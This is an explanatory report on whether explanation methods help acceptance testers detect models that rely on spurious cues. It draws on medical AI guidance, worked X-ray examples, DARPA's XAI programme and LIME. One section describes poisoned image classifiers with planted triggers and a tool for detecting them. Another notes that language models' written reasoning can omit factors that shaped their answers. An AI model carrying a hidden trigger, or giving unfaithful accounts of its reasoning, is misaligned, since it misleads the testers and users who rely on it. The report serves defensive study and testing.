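# Explanations in acceptance testing of AI systems: can they reveal reliance on spurious cues?

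## Acceptance tests, spurious cues and kinds of explanation

Acceptance testing is the set of checks by which a buyer, operator or regulator decides whether a finished system may enter service. Engineers have long applied it to software, electronics and machinery, and hospitals and public agencies now apply it to artificial intelligence (AI). Systems that learn from examples pose a particular difficulty because nobody writes down the rule they follow. Training adjusts the system until its answers match a large set of examples, and the resulting rule may rely on a spurious cue, something that merely accompanies the right answer in those examples. One image classifier, for example, recognised horses by a photographer's copyright tag. Explainable AI (XAI) is research that aims to make AI systems' decisions understandable to people. If explanations showed testers what a decision rests on, testers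 could reject systems that get right answers for wrong reasons, but researchers disagree about whether explanations can do this.

### What an acceptance test decides

IEEE's overview *Acceptance Testing* places acceptance testing at the boundary between the organisation that builds a system and the customer. A developer's own tests check that the parts work and fit together. An acceptance test checks, from the customer's side, whether the delivered system does its job under the conditions of service. The result can have contractual or regulatory force. According to CWDS's *Validation / Acceptance Test*, a glossary entry from the Californian state government, the user or another authorised body decides whether to accept the system.

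The American College of Radiology (2026), a professional society, advises imaging sites to run local acceptance tests before they deploy an AI tool. Under its *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, physicians who could do the task without the tool evaluate it on the site's own images, from a range of scanners, against measures the site fixed beforehand. The tool's maker takes no part in the discussion about whether to deploy it. The document encourages but does not require makers to indicate which parts of an input most influenced an output.

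Mahmood, Shukla-Dave and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence in medicine*, divide acceptance testing into stages. The vendor supplies instructions, a reference dataset, the performance expected on it, and details of the patients whose data were used to develop the tool. Local staff install the tool and confirm that it performs as promised on the vendor's data. Clinicians and testers then run it on past local cases, subgroup by subgroup, and finally in the live workflow before its output is allowed to affect care. To support testing on local data, they cite a commercial tool that was less accurate on a local test set and made some errors that remained unexplained.

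A developer debugging a model is better placed to find spurious cues than an acceptance tester. The developer usually has the training data, knows how it was collected, and can retrain the model and check it again, so each fault found is progress. An acceptance tester often did not build the system, may never see the training data, and must give a verdict on the system as delivered. Above all, the tester does not know which faults to suspect. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with an engineer who receives a trained model for detecting knee arthritis in X-rays. A hospital is about to deploy the model, and the engineer does not know that it relies on a hospital tag in the image.

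### A worked example

The tag is a spurious cue, an input feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but has no meaningful connection to the task, so it may stop predicting the answer once the system is in use. Many papers call this a shortcut. To see why ordinary accuracy tests miss it, suppose a developer has 1,000 X-rays, half of them from patients with a disease, and a hospital tag appears on them as follows.

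| | Tag | No tag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Healthy | 50 | 450 | 500 |

A model that uses only the tag, and predicts "disease" whenever the tag is present, gets 450 diseased and 450 healthy films right, or 90%. The developer then runs a held-out test, which uses films from the same source that were kept out of training. The tag is as closely linked to disease in those films as in the training films, so the model scores 90% again.

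Suppose that at a second hospital the tag is unrelated to disease, a share *t* of all films carry it, and half the patients are ill. The model is right only about ill patients with the tag and healthy patients without it, so its accuracy is ½*t* + ½(1 − *t*) = 50%, whatever the value of *t*. The held-out score did not indicate this failure. If the second hospital prints no tags, the model classifies every patient as healthy and misses every case of disease.

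A rival model that uses the lungs might be right 85% of the time at both hospitals. It scores five points lower than the tag reader on the held-out test, so a buyer who relies on that test picks the wrong model. Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, measured a similar reversal in predicting which of two numerical optimisation algorithms will do better on a given problem. They transformed the test problems in a way that leaves the algorithms' behaviour unchanged. A predictor using all the standard features had an R² (the share of variation that the predictions account for) of 0.85 on the original problems and 0.23 on the transformed ones. A predictor restricted to features that the transformation does not affect scored 0.45 on both.

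The X-ray example has a real counterpart. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from three institutions to test how well models generalized from one to another. Bell and Wang (2024) recount in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* that Zech and colleagues found a model had learned to detect a metal token that technicians lay on the patient. Technicians at different hospitals place the token slightly differently, so it indicated the hospital and therefore how common the disease was there.

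A fall in accuracy at a new site does not by itself prove that a model relied on a spurious cue. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a systematic review, found lower performance on outside data in all six studies it covered. In one of them, specificity, the share of people without the condition whom the model correctly clears, dropped from 94% to 70%. But the new patients in that study were older people with injuries, and their anatomy or the quality of their scans may explain the drop.

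Models pick up such cues because standard training minimises the average error over the examples, regardless of which features the model uses. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) adds that the cue is often easier to learn or less noisy than the real signs. For example, a printed tag varies less from one X-ray film to the next than the appearance of a diseased lung.

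However, a model may not use a cue that is present in the data. *UNMASK* (2026), which presents a method for finding spurious cues in text classifiers, distinguishes between which attributes go with the label in the training data and which of those the trained model exploits. Testers can investigate the second question with a behavioural test, in which they change or select inputs and observe the outputs without looking inside the model. In one such test, the insertion test, the tester adds a suspected cue to inputs and counts how often the output changes. If the tester pastes the tag onto the 500 films that lack it, the tag reader switches all 500 answers from "healthy" to "disease", while the lung reader should switch almost none. Adebayo and colleagues turn the count into a score between 0 and 1, and treat a model above 0.85 as reliant on the cue and one below 0.1 as not reliant on it.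 An acceptance tester can only use this test on a cue that somebody has already thought of.

### Who says that a cue is spurious?

Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) state in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* that researchers have no agreed formal definition of a shortcut. They distinguish three views, which define a shortcut as a feature that fails when the data change, one whose link to the label is not causal, or one that small deliberate changes to the input can disrupt. They propose a fourth definition, under which a feature is a shortcut only relative to another feature.

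The disagreement matters even for the tag. *UNMASK* gives a purely statistical criterion, under which an attribute *a* and a label *y* form a spurious pair if P(*y* | *a*) differs from P(*y*) in the training data. The tag meets this criterion, since 90% of tagged films show disease against 50% of all films, but so would a shadow on the lung. Someone must still separate the artefacts from the symptoms. Tanaka and colleagues require that the cue add information about the answer during training, beyond what the relevant features supply, and none during deployment. This is closer to what a tester cares about, but applying it requires knowing what the deployment data will look like. *The Clever Hans Mirage*, a 2024 survey, defines a spurious attribute as one that is not predictive of the label, whereas *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* allows a spurious correlation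 to be perfect and uses relevance to the intended task as the test. Water in the background is spurious if the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds by their features, but relevant if the task is to sort them by habitat.

Bell and Wang examined how 287 machine learning papers justify calling a correlation spurious. Only 12 (4%) used the causal definition that is standard in statistics. The others judged a correlation by whether it generalises (44%), is relevant to the task (36%), does harm (28%) or is one a person would use (18%), and some papers gave more than one reason. There are practical reasons to set the causal definition aside. For example, night-time brightness and tidal range are correlated because both follow the moon, so a forecaster could predict one from the other quite well even though neither causes the other.

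Despite the disagreement, calling a cue spurious requires knowledge of the subject. Adebayo and colleagues, whose definition this report follows, hold that domain expertise must determine whether a cue is spurious. *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (2025) recommends that clinicians flag variables that accompany the outcome through workflow or institutional habit but could not plausibly cause it, such as an instrument that surgeons use only at a certain stage of a disease. Identifying a spurious cue is harder when people cannot perceive it, which is the subject of *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026).

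### Kinds of explanation

Much of XAI consists of post hoc explanations, which use a separate method to explain a trained model's decision after the fact. The most common kind is the attribution map, which scores each part of an input by its importance to the output. For an X-ray, the scores appear as a heat map over the film. If a model relies on the tag, a good map would highlight the tag.

A concept score measures how sensitive a model's output is to a concept that a person has named. The tester supplies examples of the concept, here pictures of hospital tags, and the method estimates how strongly the answer "disease" depends on it. A training-example ranking lists the training examples that most influenced a decision. For the model that relies on tags, most films at the top of the list should have tags, but the tester has to notice what those films have in common.

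Other approaches do not explain each decision separately. A readable model ("inherently interpretable" in the literature) has a rule that people can inspect in full, such as a short decision tree. In the example, the rule would be that a tag means disease, and any radiologist would reject it on sight. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn that a claim of inherent interpretability needs to be verified. Researchers had made this claim about attention mechanisms, which weight some words above others in a language model, before later work cast doubt on what those weights reveal.

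Specialists can also trace how a network internally represents its input and computes its answer, an approach usually called mechanistic interpretability. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) describes detecting spurious correlations as still a significant challenge for this approach. One popular tool, the sparse autoencoder, breaks a network's activity into simpler components. It has shown promise where the spurious feature is simple, but often finds nothing on data unlike the training data.

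Finally, a language model can write out how it reached its answer, which is the easiest kind of explanation for a tester to read. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that such accounts are highly plausible but of questionable faithfulness, partly because the model generates them by the same process as the answer and has no separate access to how that process works. *State over Tokens* (2025) collects evidence that the written steps can leave out factors that affected the answer.

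### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it reports what the model uses. It is plausible if people find it convincing, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg think confusing the two is dangerous. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in that case. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) lists hiding spurious correlations among the dangers of persuasive but unfaithful explanations.

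In acceptance testing, the most useful explanation of the tag reader is a faithful one that looks wrong, because that alerts testers to the model's reliance on the tag. A method that people prefer because its heat maps always fall on the lungs would be useless or even harmful, since it would hide that reliance.

Testers cannot judge by eye whether an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that testers who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Better decisions by users do not show that explanations are faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users learn to trust the nicer-looking explanations and their results improve, although none of the highlights is faithful.

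### Missed cues, false alarms and evidence of absence

A tester who uses explanations to check for spurious cues can make two kinds of error. A missed cue is passing a model that relies on a spurious cue, which can harm patients or customers. A false alarm is reporting that a model relies on a spurious cue when it doesn't. False alarms can keep a sound system out of service, and testers who see many of them may start to ignore the method.

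In most published successes of explanation methods, researchers had a faulty model, and a heat map or a ranking revealed the fault. One demonstration is enough to show that a model relies on the tag. But acceptance requires evidence that a fault is absent, so a tester would have to rule out the tag, the scanner type, the patient's position and every cue that nobody has thought of. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a similar imbalance for faithfulness. A single counterexample disproves it, while a proof might require checking every possible input.

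No test can meet that standard, and acceptance testers in other fields do not demand it. Testers can reasonably ask for a method that would probably have found the fault if there had been one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 20 of 100 models submitted for acceptance rely on a spurious cue. An explanation method exposes 12 of the 20 and raises a false alarm on 8 of the 80 sound models. It then gives 80 models a clean report, and 8 of those are faulty. A clean report therefore reduces the risk that a model is faulty from 20% to 10%, which is useful, though perhaps not enough for a hospital. If the method exposed only 2 of the 20, with the same 8 false alarms, it would give 90 models a clean report, and 18 of those would be faulty. The risk after a clean report would still be 20%, the same as before the test.

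## What explainable AI programmes promised people who test systems

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran a large programme on explainable AI from 2017 to 2021. DARPA mainly wanted to help the people who use AI systems, and the programme mostly measured things other than missed cues and false alarms. However, one of its eleven development teams named its project after acceptance testing, and another studied whether people could tell tampered models from clean ones.

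### DARPA's goals and methods

DARPA called for proposals for its explainable AI programme in 2016, and the teams started work in May 2017. Two years later Gunning and Aha, the programme's founding manager and lead evaluator, published an account of it, *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*. They wrote that an explainable system should give users its reasons, show them its strengths and weaknesses, and let them anticipate how it will behave. Their typical users include an intelligence analyst who must decide whether to act on a system's recommendation and an operator who sends out an autonomous vehicle. These users usually encounter a system after somebody else has accepted it. But anticipating behaviour also matters to testers, because a tester who could foresee how the tag reader would behave at a second hospital would reject it.

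DARPA assumed a trade-off between accuracy and explainability. Gunning and Aha illustrate it with a graph on which deep neural networks perform best and are hardest to explain, while decision trees perform worst and are easiest to explain. They call the graph "notional", and it plots no measurements. If the trade-off is real, a buyer who insists on an explainable model must accept lower accuracy.

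The programme had three strategies for getting more of both. The first, "deep explanation", modifies neural networks so that they learn features people can understand, or produce explanations along with their answers. The second, "interpretable models", tries to make readable models, such as lists of rules, more accurate. The third, "model induction", treats a system as a black box, observes how its outputs change with its inputs, and fits a simpler model that approximates it, as a method called LIME did in 2016.

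DARPA's two problem areas were data analysis (mostly of images, video and text) and the control of autonomous systems. Of the eleven teams, five worked only on data analysis, three only on autonomy and three on both. A twelfth team, at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory oversaw the evaluation.

| Team | Approach | What the user sees |
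|---|---|---|
| UC Berkeley | Extra networks trained to explain a first one; networks built from explicit modules | Explanations chosen to suit the user's beliefs |
| Charles River Analytics | Experiments on a trained network to build a causal model of it | Narratives of what influenced the output |
| UCLA | Graphs that break scenes and tasks into parts | A dialogue about parts, causes and goals |
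| Oregon State | Hand-written programs in which a network learns to make certain choices | An interface for acceptance testing |
| PARC | Layers that translate learned behaviour into human concepts | Maps of a drone's decisions; tools to assess its competence |
| Carnegie Mellon | More readable agents that learn by trial and error | Descriptions of behaviour; influential training data |
| SRI International | Networks that pick out relevant parts of the input | Visual evidence with a written justification |
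| Raytheon BBN | Networks whose units match named concepts | Statements, images, similar cases, rejected alternatives |
| UT Dallas | Probabilistic logic models, including decision trees | Diagrams that users can explore and correct |
| Texas A&M | Simple models trained to mimic deep ones | Heat maps and clusters of topics |
| Rutgers | Selection of the examples that best teach a person what a model infers | The selected examples |

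Several of these approaches could in principle help find spurious cues. Charles River Analytics, for instance, systematically included and removed concepts to see how each affected a network's output. This method could reveal the X-ray model's reliance on hospital tags, but the user has to define the concepts first, so someone must already have thought of tags as a possible cue.

By the end of the programme, DARPA had evidence against a strict trade-off between accuracy and explainability. *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a 2021 set of slides by Turek, the programme's second manager, describes a Berkeley technique called guided zoom, which compares the evidence behind a new decision with the evidence the network acquired in training and can then correct the decision. Accuracy rose from 82.3% to 85.0% on pictures of birds, from 86.9% to 88.3% on dogs, and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft. The gain might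 not carry over to models that rely on spurious cues. In the X-ray example, the network learned in training to treat the tag as evidence of disease, so a new decision based on the tag would probably pass the comparison.

### What counted as a good explanation

Gunning and Aha argue that researchers must judge an explanation by how much it helps people, which requires psychological experiments. The programme measured four main things:

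- **Satisfaction:** how clear and useful users say the explanation is.
- **Mental model:** how well users understand the system and can predict what it will do in new situations.
- **Task performance:** whether users do their own job better with the explanation.
- **Trust:** whether users know when to rely on the system and when not to.

A fifth measure, correctability, covered whether users could identify and correct the system's errors. This is the closest of the five to a tester's job, but DARPA marked it "extra credit", and it does not appear in Gunning and Aha's table of measurement categories for the first evaluations. The teams were to compare people working with full, partial and no explanations, and also people using a standard system that could not produce explanations.

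None of these measures directly checks whether an explanation is faithful. As Jacovi and Goldberg argued, neither users' judgement nor their improved performance can establish that.

The mental-model measure is more useful to a tester if the test cases are well chosen. Suppose a radiologist whose own diagnoses are always correct wrongly believes that the tag reader examines the lungs. If asked to predict its answers on the 1,000 films in the earlier example, the radiologist would expect a correct diagnosis each time and would be right on 900 of them. This score of 90% would suggest a good understanding of the model, even though the radiologist has completely misunderstood how it works. To expose the misunderstanding, the evaluator would have to include many films on which the tag and the disease disagree, and would need to suspect the tag to choose them.

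Turek describes a study by Rutgers and GE Healthcare of a program that classified chest images for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. Radiologists saw examples selected to teach them how the program decided. They predicted its answers better than they predicted the condition itself, which suggests that the examples taught them something about the program beyond the right diagnosis. However, a person can learn to predict a program's answers without knowing which feature of the image produces them.

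### Where testers came in

DARPA's plans included testers from the start, although in a minor role. Gunning (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, lists Oregon State University's project as "Explanation-Informed Acceptance Testing of Deep Adaptive Programs" and says the project's interface would serve test pilots. PARC planned a module that would let test pilots refine and train a system. Gunning, Stefik and colleagues (2019), in *XAI*, still assume that an explanation goes to an end user, but they add other users, including a "test operator" who needs to see where a system could improve. They also say that researchers had no common way to measure whether an explainable system is more intelligible than one without explanations.

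Turek's slides include acceptance testing and regulatory review in a timeline of a system's development and use. Turek classes the subject expert who tests and evaluates a system as a kind of developer, and says that developers use explanations to modify and refine the system. Policymakers and regulators are a separate group, who want to know whether patterns of decisions are defensible and meet the rules. A buyer's acceptance tester fits neither description well, because they usually can't modify the system and may need to find a fault that breaks no written rule.

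### What the user studies found

About 12,700 people took part in the programme's user studies. Researchers guided about 1,900 of them through the experiments, and the other 10,800 worked unsupervised, for example through an online marketplace for small jobs. DARPA had planned for the teams to demonstrate their methods on common problems in the second phase, but chose a wider range of problems instead. The programme therefore produced no overall ranking that a tester could use to choose a method.

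According to Turek, users preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved people's performance only when the task was hard enough for help to matter, and the mental effort of interpreting them could make performance worse. Letting users advise a system increased their trust in it significantly more than explanations alone did.

People's preference for explanations is weak evidence that explanations would help a tester, since people may also like unfaithful ones. Explanations helped more when the AI was wrong and were particularly valuable in unusual cases, which is more promising. But the tag reader is wrong on only one held-out film in ten, so a tester who examines explanations only for its errors would skip the 450 films on which the tag led it to diagnose disease correctly.

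### Oregon State's after-action reviews

*Pulling back the curtain on neural networks* (Frandzel, 2022) reports that the Oregon State team received a four-year grant of $7.1 million. The team wanted people who know a subject, but not AI, to be able to say when they would let an AI system act for them. *From "no clear winner" to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process* (Dodge, Anderson and colleagues) describes how the team came to think that explanations alone were not enough.

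In the first of these experiments, 124 people watched an AI agent make 14 decisions in a simple strategy game. One group saw no explanations, a second saw attribution maps, a third saw bars showing the rewards the agent expected, and a fourth saw both maps and bars. Only the fourth group described the agent's reasoning significantly better than the group without explanations. In every group, participants' success at predicting the agent's next move varied greatly from one decision to the next, and nobody seemed to improve with practice.

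The team then built an agent that plans ahead in a game based on *StarCraft II*. It considers possible moves, predicts what would follow from each, and estimates its chances of winning. The researchers could show users these steps as a branching diagram. In a study of 22 people, those who saw the agent's predictions made 48 statements about its reasoning that drew on the explanations, including nine reports of flaws. Those who saw an agent without predictions made 20 such statements, including four reports of flaws.

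Participants still had to work out how to use the diagrams. The researchers therefore adapted the after-action review, which the US Army devised in the 1970s to learn from training exercises. A facilitator first explains the setting and the agent's objective. For each decision, the reviewer then considers what should have happened, what did happen, why, and what to learn from it. At the end, the reviewer draws lessons from all the decisions. *Keeping It "Organized and Logical"* (Mai, Khanna and colleagues, 2020) reports the first trial of this procedure, a qualitative study that revealed both strengths and weaknesses. Dodge, Khanna and colleagues later found that participants thought the procedure helped them organise their thoughts and reason logically about the agent.

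Khanna, Dodge and colleagues then ran a controlled experiment, reported in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (2022). They recruited 65 people who had played strategy games for at least ten hours but had never taken a class in AI, and assigned each by coin toss to work with or without the review. Both groups watched the same game and saw the same explanations. The researchers told participants in advance that the agent would lose and asked them to find problems in its actions. The review group also had to say why the agent made each decision and what they would change. People in this group answered similar questions about every problem they reported, could give each problem a label, and had to finish one row of the diagram before starting another.

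The explanations contained ten known bugs, all of them errors in the agent's predictions. In one, the agent predicted it would face two soldiers of a certain type in the next round, although its opponent had only one building that could produce them, at a rate of one per round.

| | With review (33 people) | Without review (32 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported per person | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Share of the ten bugs found | 23% | 8% |
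| Precision of the reports | 18% | 12% |

Precision here is the number of bugs a person found divided by the number of problems they reported. Each of the ten bugs was found by more people in the review group than in the other group. Khanna and colleagues write that review participants were almost six times as likely to find a given bug, but that figure is an odds ratio. The review group found about three times as large a share of the bugs as the other group. Some of this advantage may come from the extra time the review group spent on the task.

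The experiment is good evidence that a structured procedure helps people to use explanations. Other studies have since taken up the idea, including *How Far Are We?* (2023), a study of generative AI in software engineering, which used an adapted version so that all participants would assess the tool's faults in the same way. However, even the review group missed more than three-quarters of the bugs, although several conditions were favourable. Participants knew the agent had problems, and the researchers had exaggerated some bugs that were too subtle to notice and cut the diagram down to a part that contained all ten bugs. But sessions lasted only two hours, and Khanna and colleagues think more time would have raised the scores.

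The explanations were also unusually faithful, because the diagram came directly from the search that the agent used to choose its moves. An X-ray classifier has no such diagram. The bugs also contradicted the rules of the game or the agent's other predictions, so an attentive player could recognise them as errors. A model that relies on a hospital tag can give answers that look reasonable and contradict nothing.

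### Poisoned classifiers

The programme's other relevant experiment concerned cues planted by an attacker. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) gives the example of a model that classifies ordinary stop signs correctly but misclassifies any with a yellow sticky note, because an attacker tampered with its training data. Researchers call such a model poisoned, and the planted cue a trigger or trojan. Like a spurious cue, a trigger changes the model's answer for no good reason, and ordinary accuracy tests miss it. But a trigger is normally absent from the test data, whereas a hospital tag is present and helps the model score well.

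*Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken* (Sun, Agarwal and Kolter, 2020) presents a tool to help people recognise poisoned image classifiers without seeing the trigger or the training data. The tool alters images to change the classifier's answer. If the classifier is poisoned, the altered images often contain conspicuous patches of colour. The user can cut out a suspicious patch, paste it onto other images and see whether the classifier's answers change.

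Fifteen people with a background in computer science, split into three groups of five, tried to identify poisoned classifiers. They first saw ten classifiers labelled as poisoned or clean, then judged fifty more. People with the full tool were right 89% of the time, compared with 68% for those with a simpler version and 52% for those with attribution maps. When users of the full tool pasted their chosen patches onto images, a poisoned classifier gave the attacker's answer 97% of the time, while clean classifiers made errors on 6% of the images.

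The result is encouraging because the tool helped people find the cue as well as confirm it. An insertion test needs a suspected cue to insert, and here the altered images supplied one. The comparison with attribution maps is less informative than it looks, because the maps described clean images. Those images didn't contain the trigger, so no map could have highlighted it. A map could highlight a hospital tag, because the tag is visible on the test films.

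Other reasons for caution are that each group had only five people and that all of them knew some classifiers were poisoned. Sun and colleagues also left out triggers that affect the whole image, such as colour filters. When they planted a black-and-white trigger in a classifier that recognises pandas, the altered images showed no clear patch of colour, because pandas are also black and white. Natural spurious cues may often blend in like this. Turek concludes that automated systems should first select suspicious models and people should make the final decision.

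Neither experiment measured whether people can find a spurious cue that nobody suspects, nor did any measure in DARPA's evaluation plan. The closest example is an anecdote from Frandzel, who reports that Fuxin Li, a member of the Oregon State team, developed an explanation algorithm that exposed a fault in a network trained to recognise COVID-19 from chest X-rays. Among other features, the network used a large letter "R" that marks the right side of the image. This shows that an explanation can reveal a spurious cue in a medical model, but not how often it does so.

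### What official guidance asks for

Official guidance treats explainability mainly as a property that a system should have, and says less about using explanations to find faults. A US National Academies committee wrote a report on testing AI for the Department of the Air Force. One chapter, *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), recommends that the department's definition of AI assurance consider whether a system is "trustworthy and appropriately explainable", but doesn't say how a tester should decide what is appropriate. It also lists a lack of explainability among the major risks of AI systems, alongside conditions that differ from the training data, deliberate attacks, bias and threats to privacy. The committee wants testers to assess how each risk affects a system's usefulness in operation. One speaker told the committee that leaders might sometimes have to field a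 very capable system that was not completely explainable.

The committee found in 2023 that the Pentagon's operational testing office had not yet published formal department-wide guidance on AI. In the meantime, it advised the Air Force to consider adopting test frameworks from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. These cover the testing of AI systems, how people and systems work together, operational tests, and responsible use. The committee also endorsed the view that the purpose of testing is to produce evidence for an argument that a system deserves confidence in a particular setting. On that view, an explanation is useful to the extent that it adds to the evidence, as a faithful explanation that exposes a spurious cue clearly would.

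The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published four voluntary principles for explainable AI in 2021. A system should give evidence or reasons for its outputs, and the people who receive these explanations should be able to understand them. The explanations should correctly reflect how the system reached its outputs, which is in effect a demand for faithfulness. The system should also operate only in the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is sufficiently confident. NIST's later framework for managing AI risk, which the Air Force committee recommends, lists "explainable and interpretable" among the characteristics of trustworthy AI.

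The European Union's AI Act of 2024 imposes legal duties on providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or as safety components of medical devices. Many of these duties were originally to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for systems in listed areas such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

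Under the Act, providers must make a high-risk system transparent enough for the organisations that deploy it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Where applicable, the instructions must describe any features that help explain the output. The people who oversee the system must be able to interpret its output correctly. Providers must also achieve appropriate accuracy and robustness, and must show that the system meets the requirements before they put it on the market. The Act does not prescribe an explanation method or require anyone to use explanations to search for spurious cues, so a provider could meet the duty to make outputs interpretable without checking whether the system relies on a cue such as a hospital tag.

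## The case that explanations expose spurious cues

Many of the researchers who develop explanation methods think that testers should use them to search for spurious cues. They argue that accuracy scores, as with the tag reader, do not show the reasons behind a model's answers. An explanation is supposed to show those reasons. A tester can learn something from explanations of a few cases and does not need a prior list of suspected cues, because the method scores every part of the input.

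In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a classifier to tell whether messages from internet discussion groups concerned Christianity or atheism. It got 94% of held-out messages right, but explanations showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The paper also cites a medical dataset in which patients' ID numbers were strongly correlated with the answer. A tester who saw only the data and the predictions would probably overlook this, but an explanation would list the ID number among the reasons for a prediction.

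In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) accept that a tester could in theory work out a model's strategy from its behaviour alone. They argue that in practice an input has far too many possible variations to try, and that test sets are often small and unrepresentative.

### How LIME works

Ribeiro and colleagues produced their explanations with LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which approximates a complicated model near one input with a simple one. For an image, it works as follows:

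1. Divide the image into patches of similar pixels.
2. Make many altered copies, each with a random selection of patches greyed out.
3. Run the model on every copy and record its output.
4. Give each copy a weight according to how close it is to the original.
5. Fit a simple model that predicts the recorded outputs from which patches are present.

For text, LIME removes words instead of patches. In both cases, the simple model is usually a weighted sum, and the parts with the largest weights form the explanation.

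Formally, let *f* be the model under test, *x* the input and *G* a family of simple models. LIME chooses the explanation

ξ(*x*) = argmin over *g* in *G* of [ *L*(*f*, *g*, πₓ) + Ω(*g*) ],

where *L* measures how badly *g* imitates *f* near *x*, and Ω measures how complicated *g* is. For weighted sums,

*L* = Σ πₓ(*z*) · (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*′))².

Here *z* is an altered copy, and *z*′ is a list of ones and zeros showing which parts of the original it keeps. The weight πₓ(*z*) = exp(−*D*(*x*, *z*)²/σ²) shrinks as the distance *D* between the copy and the original grows, at a rate set by σ. Ribeiro and colleagues limit each explanation to *K* parts by making Ω infinite for any sum that uses more.

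Suppose a tester uses LIME to explain the output of the X-ray model that reads only the hospital tag, on a film where the tag fills one patch. The model outputs 1 for every copy of the film that retains the tag and 0 for every copy that lacks it, regardless of changes to the lungs. A weighted sum with a weight of 1 on the tag and 0 on everything else fits these outputs perfectly, so LIME highlights the tag.

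LIME needs only a model's outputs, so an acceptance tester can use it even if the vendor keeps the internals secret. It was also fairly quick for 2016. Explaining one decision of a model made of 1,000 decision trees took under three seconds on a laptop, and explaining one decision of a large image network took about ten minutes.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested the faithfulness of LIME's explanations on classifiers simple enough for them to know which words each decision relied on. Each classifier used at most ten words for any decision, and LIME recovered more than 90% of those words on average. This is better evidence of faithfulness than users' approval, but it comes from models that needed little explanation.

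The researchers also tested whether explanations help people choose between models, much like the choice a buyer faces. The candidates were the classifier that used message headers and a version trained after the researchers had removed many of the misleading words.

| | Held-out messages | New web pages on religion |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned classifier | 88.6% | 69.0% |

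A buyer who relied on the held-out test would choose the worse classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues recruited 100 people from an online marketplace for each version of the experiment, without requiring any knowledge of machine learning. Each participant saw explanations of six messages, with at most six words highlighted in each, and most chose the better classifier. Participants chose correctly more often when an algorithm picked the messages so that the explanations covered as many influential words as possible. Ribeiro and colleagues did not work out how to make that selection for images.

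### Wolves and huskies

In the paper's best-known experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour or pose.

The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw the classifier's predictions for ten photographs, without explanations. Eight were right, and the two mistakes were on photographs of a wolf without snow and a husky in snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same ten photographs with LIME's explanations and answered the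 same questions. Three evaluators independently judged whether each student had mentioned snow or the background, and the majority judgment was used.

| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large for such a small group, and the students also became more certain that snow was the deciding feature. But 12 of them had already suspected snow, presumably helped by the two mistakes, which strongly suggested it. No comparison group viewed the photographs a second time without explanations, so some of the improvement may come from the second viewing. The experiment also can't show how often explanations cause false alarms, because nobody judged a classifier without this kind of flaw.

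### Relevance propagation and the horse classifier

Lapuschkin and colleagues use a different method, layer-wise relevance propagation, which requires access to the inside of the model. It starts from the model's output score, for example its score for "horse", and distributes this score backwards through the layers until every pixel has a share. The basic rule is

*R*ᵢ = Σⱼ (*z*ᵢⱼ / Σₖ *z*ₖⱼ) · *R*ⱼ,

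where *R*ⱼ is the relevance of neuron *j* in one layer and *z*ᵢⱼ is the amount that neuron *i*, in the layer below, contributed to it. Each neuron passes its relevance down in proportion to the contributions it received. The total stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixels' shares add up to the output score.

For example, suppose an X-ray model gives "disease" a score of 10, of which neuron A contributed 8 and neuron B contributed 2. Suppose also that A got three-quarters of its input from the tag and a quarter from the lungs, while B got all of its input from the lungs. The tag then receives 6 and the lungs receive 2 + 2 = 4, so the heat map would show the tag mattered more. Real applications use variants of the rule, partly to avoid dividing by numbers close to zero.

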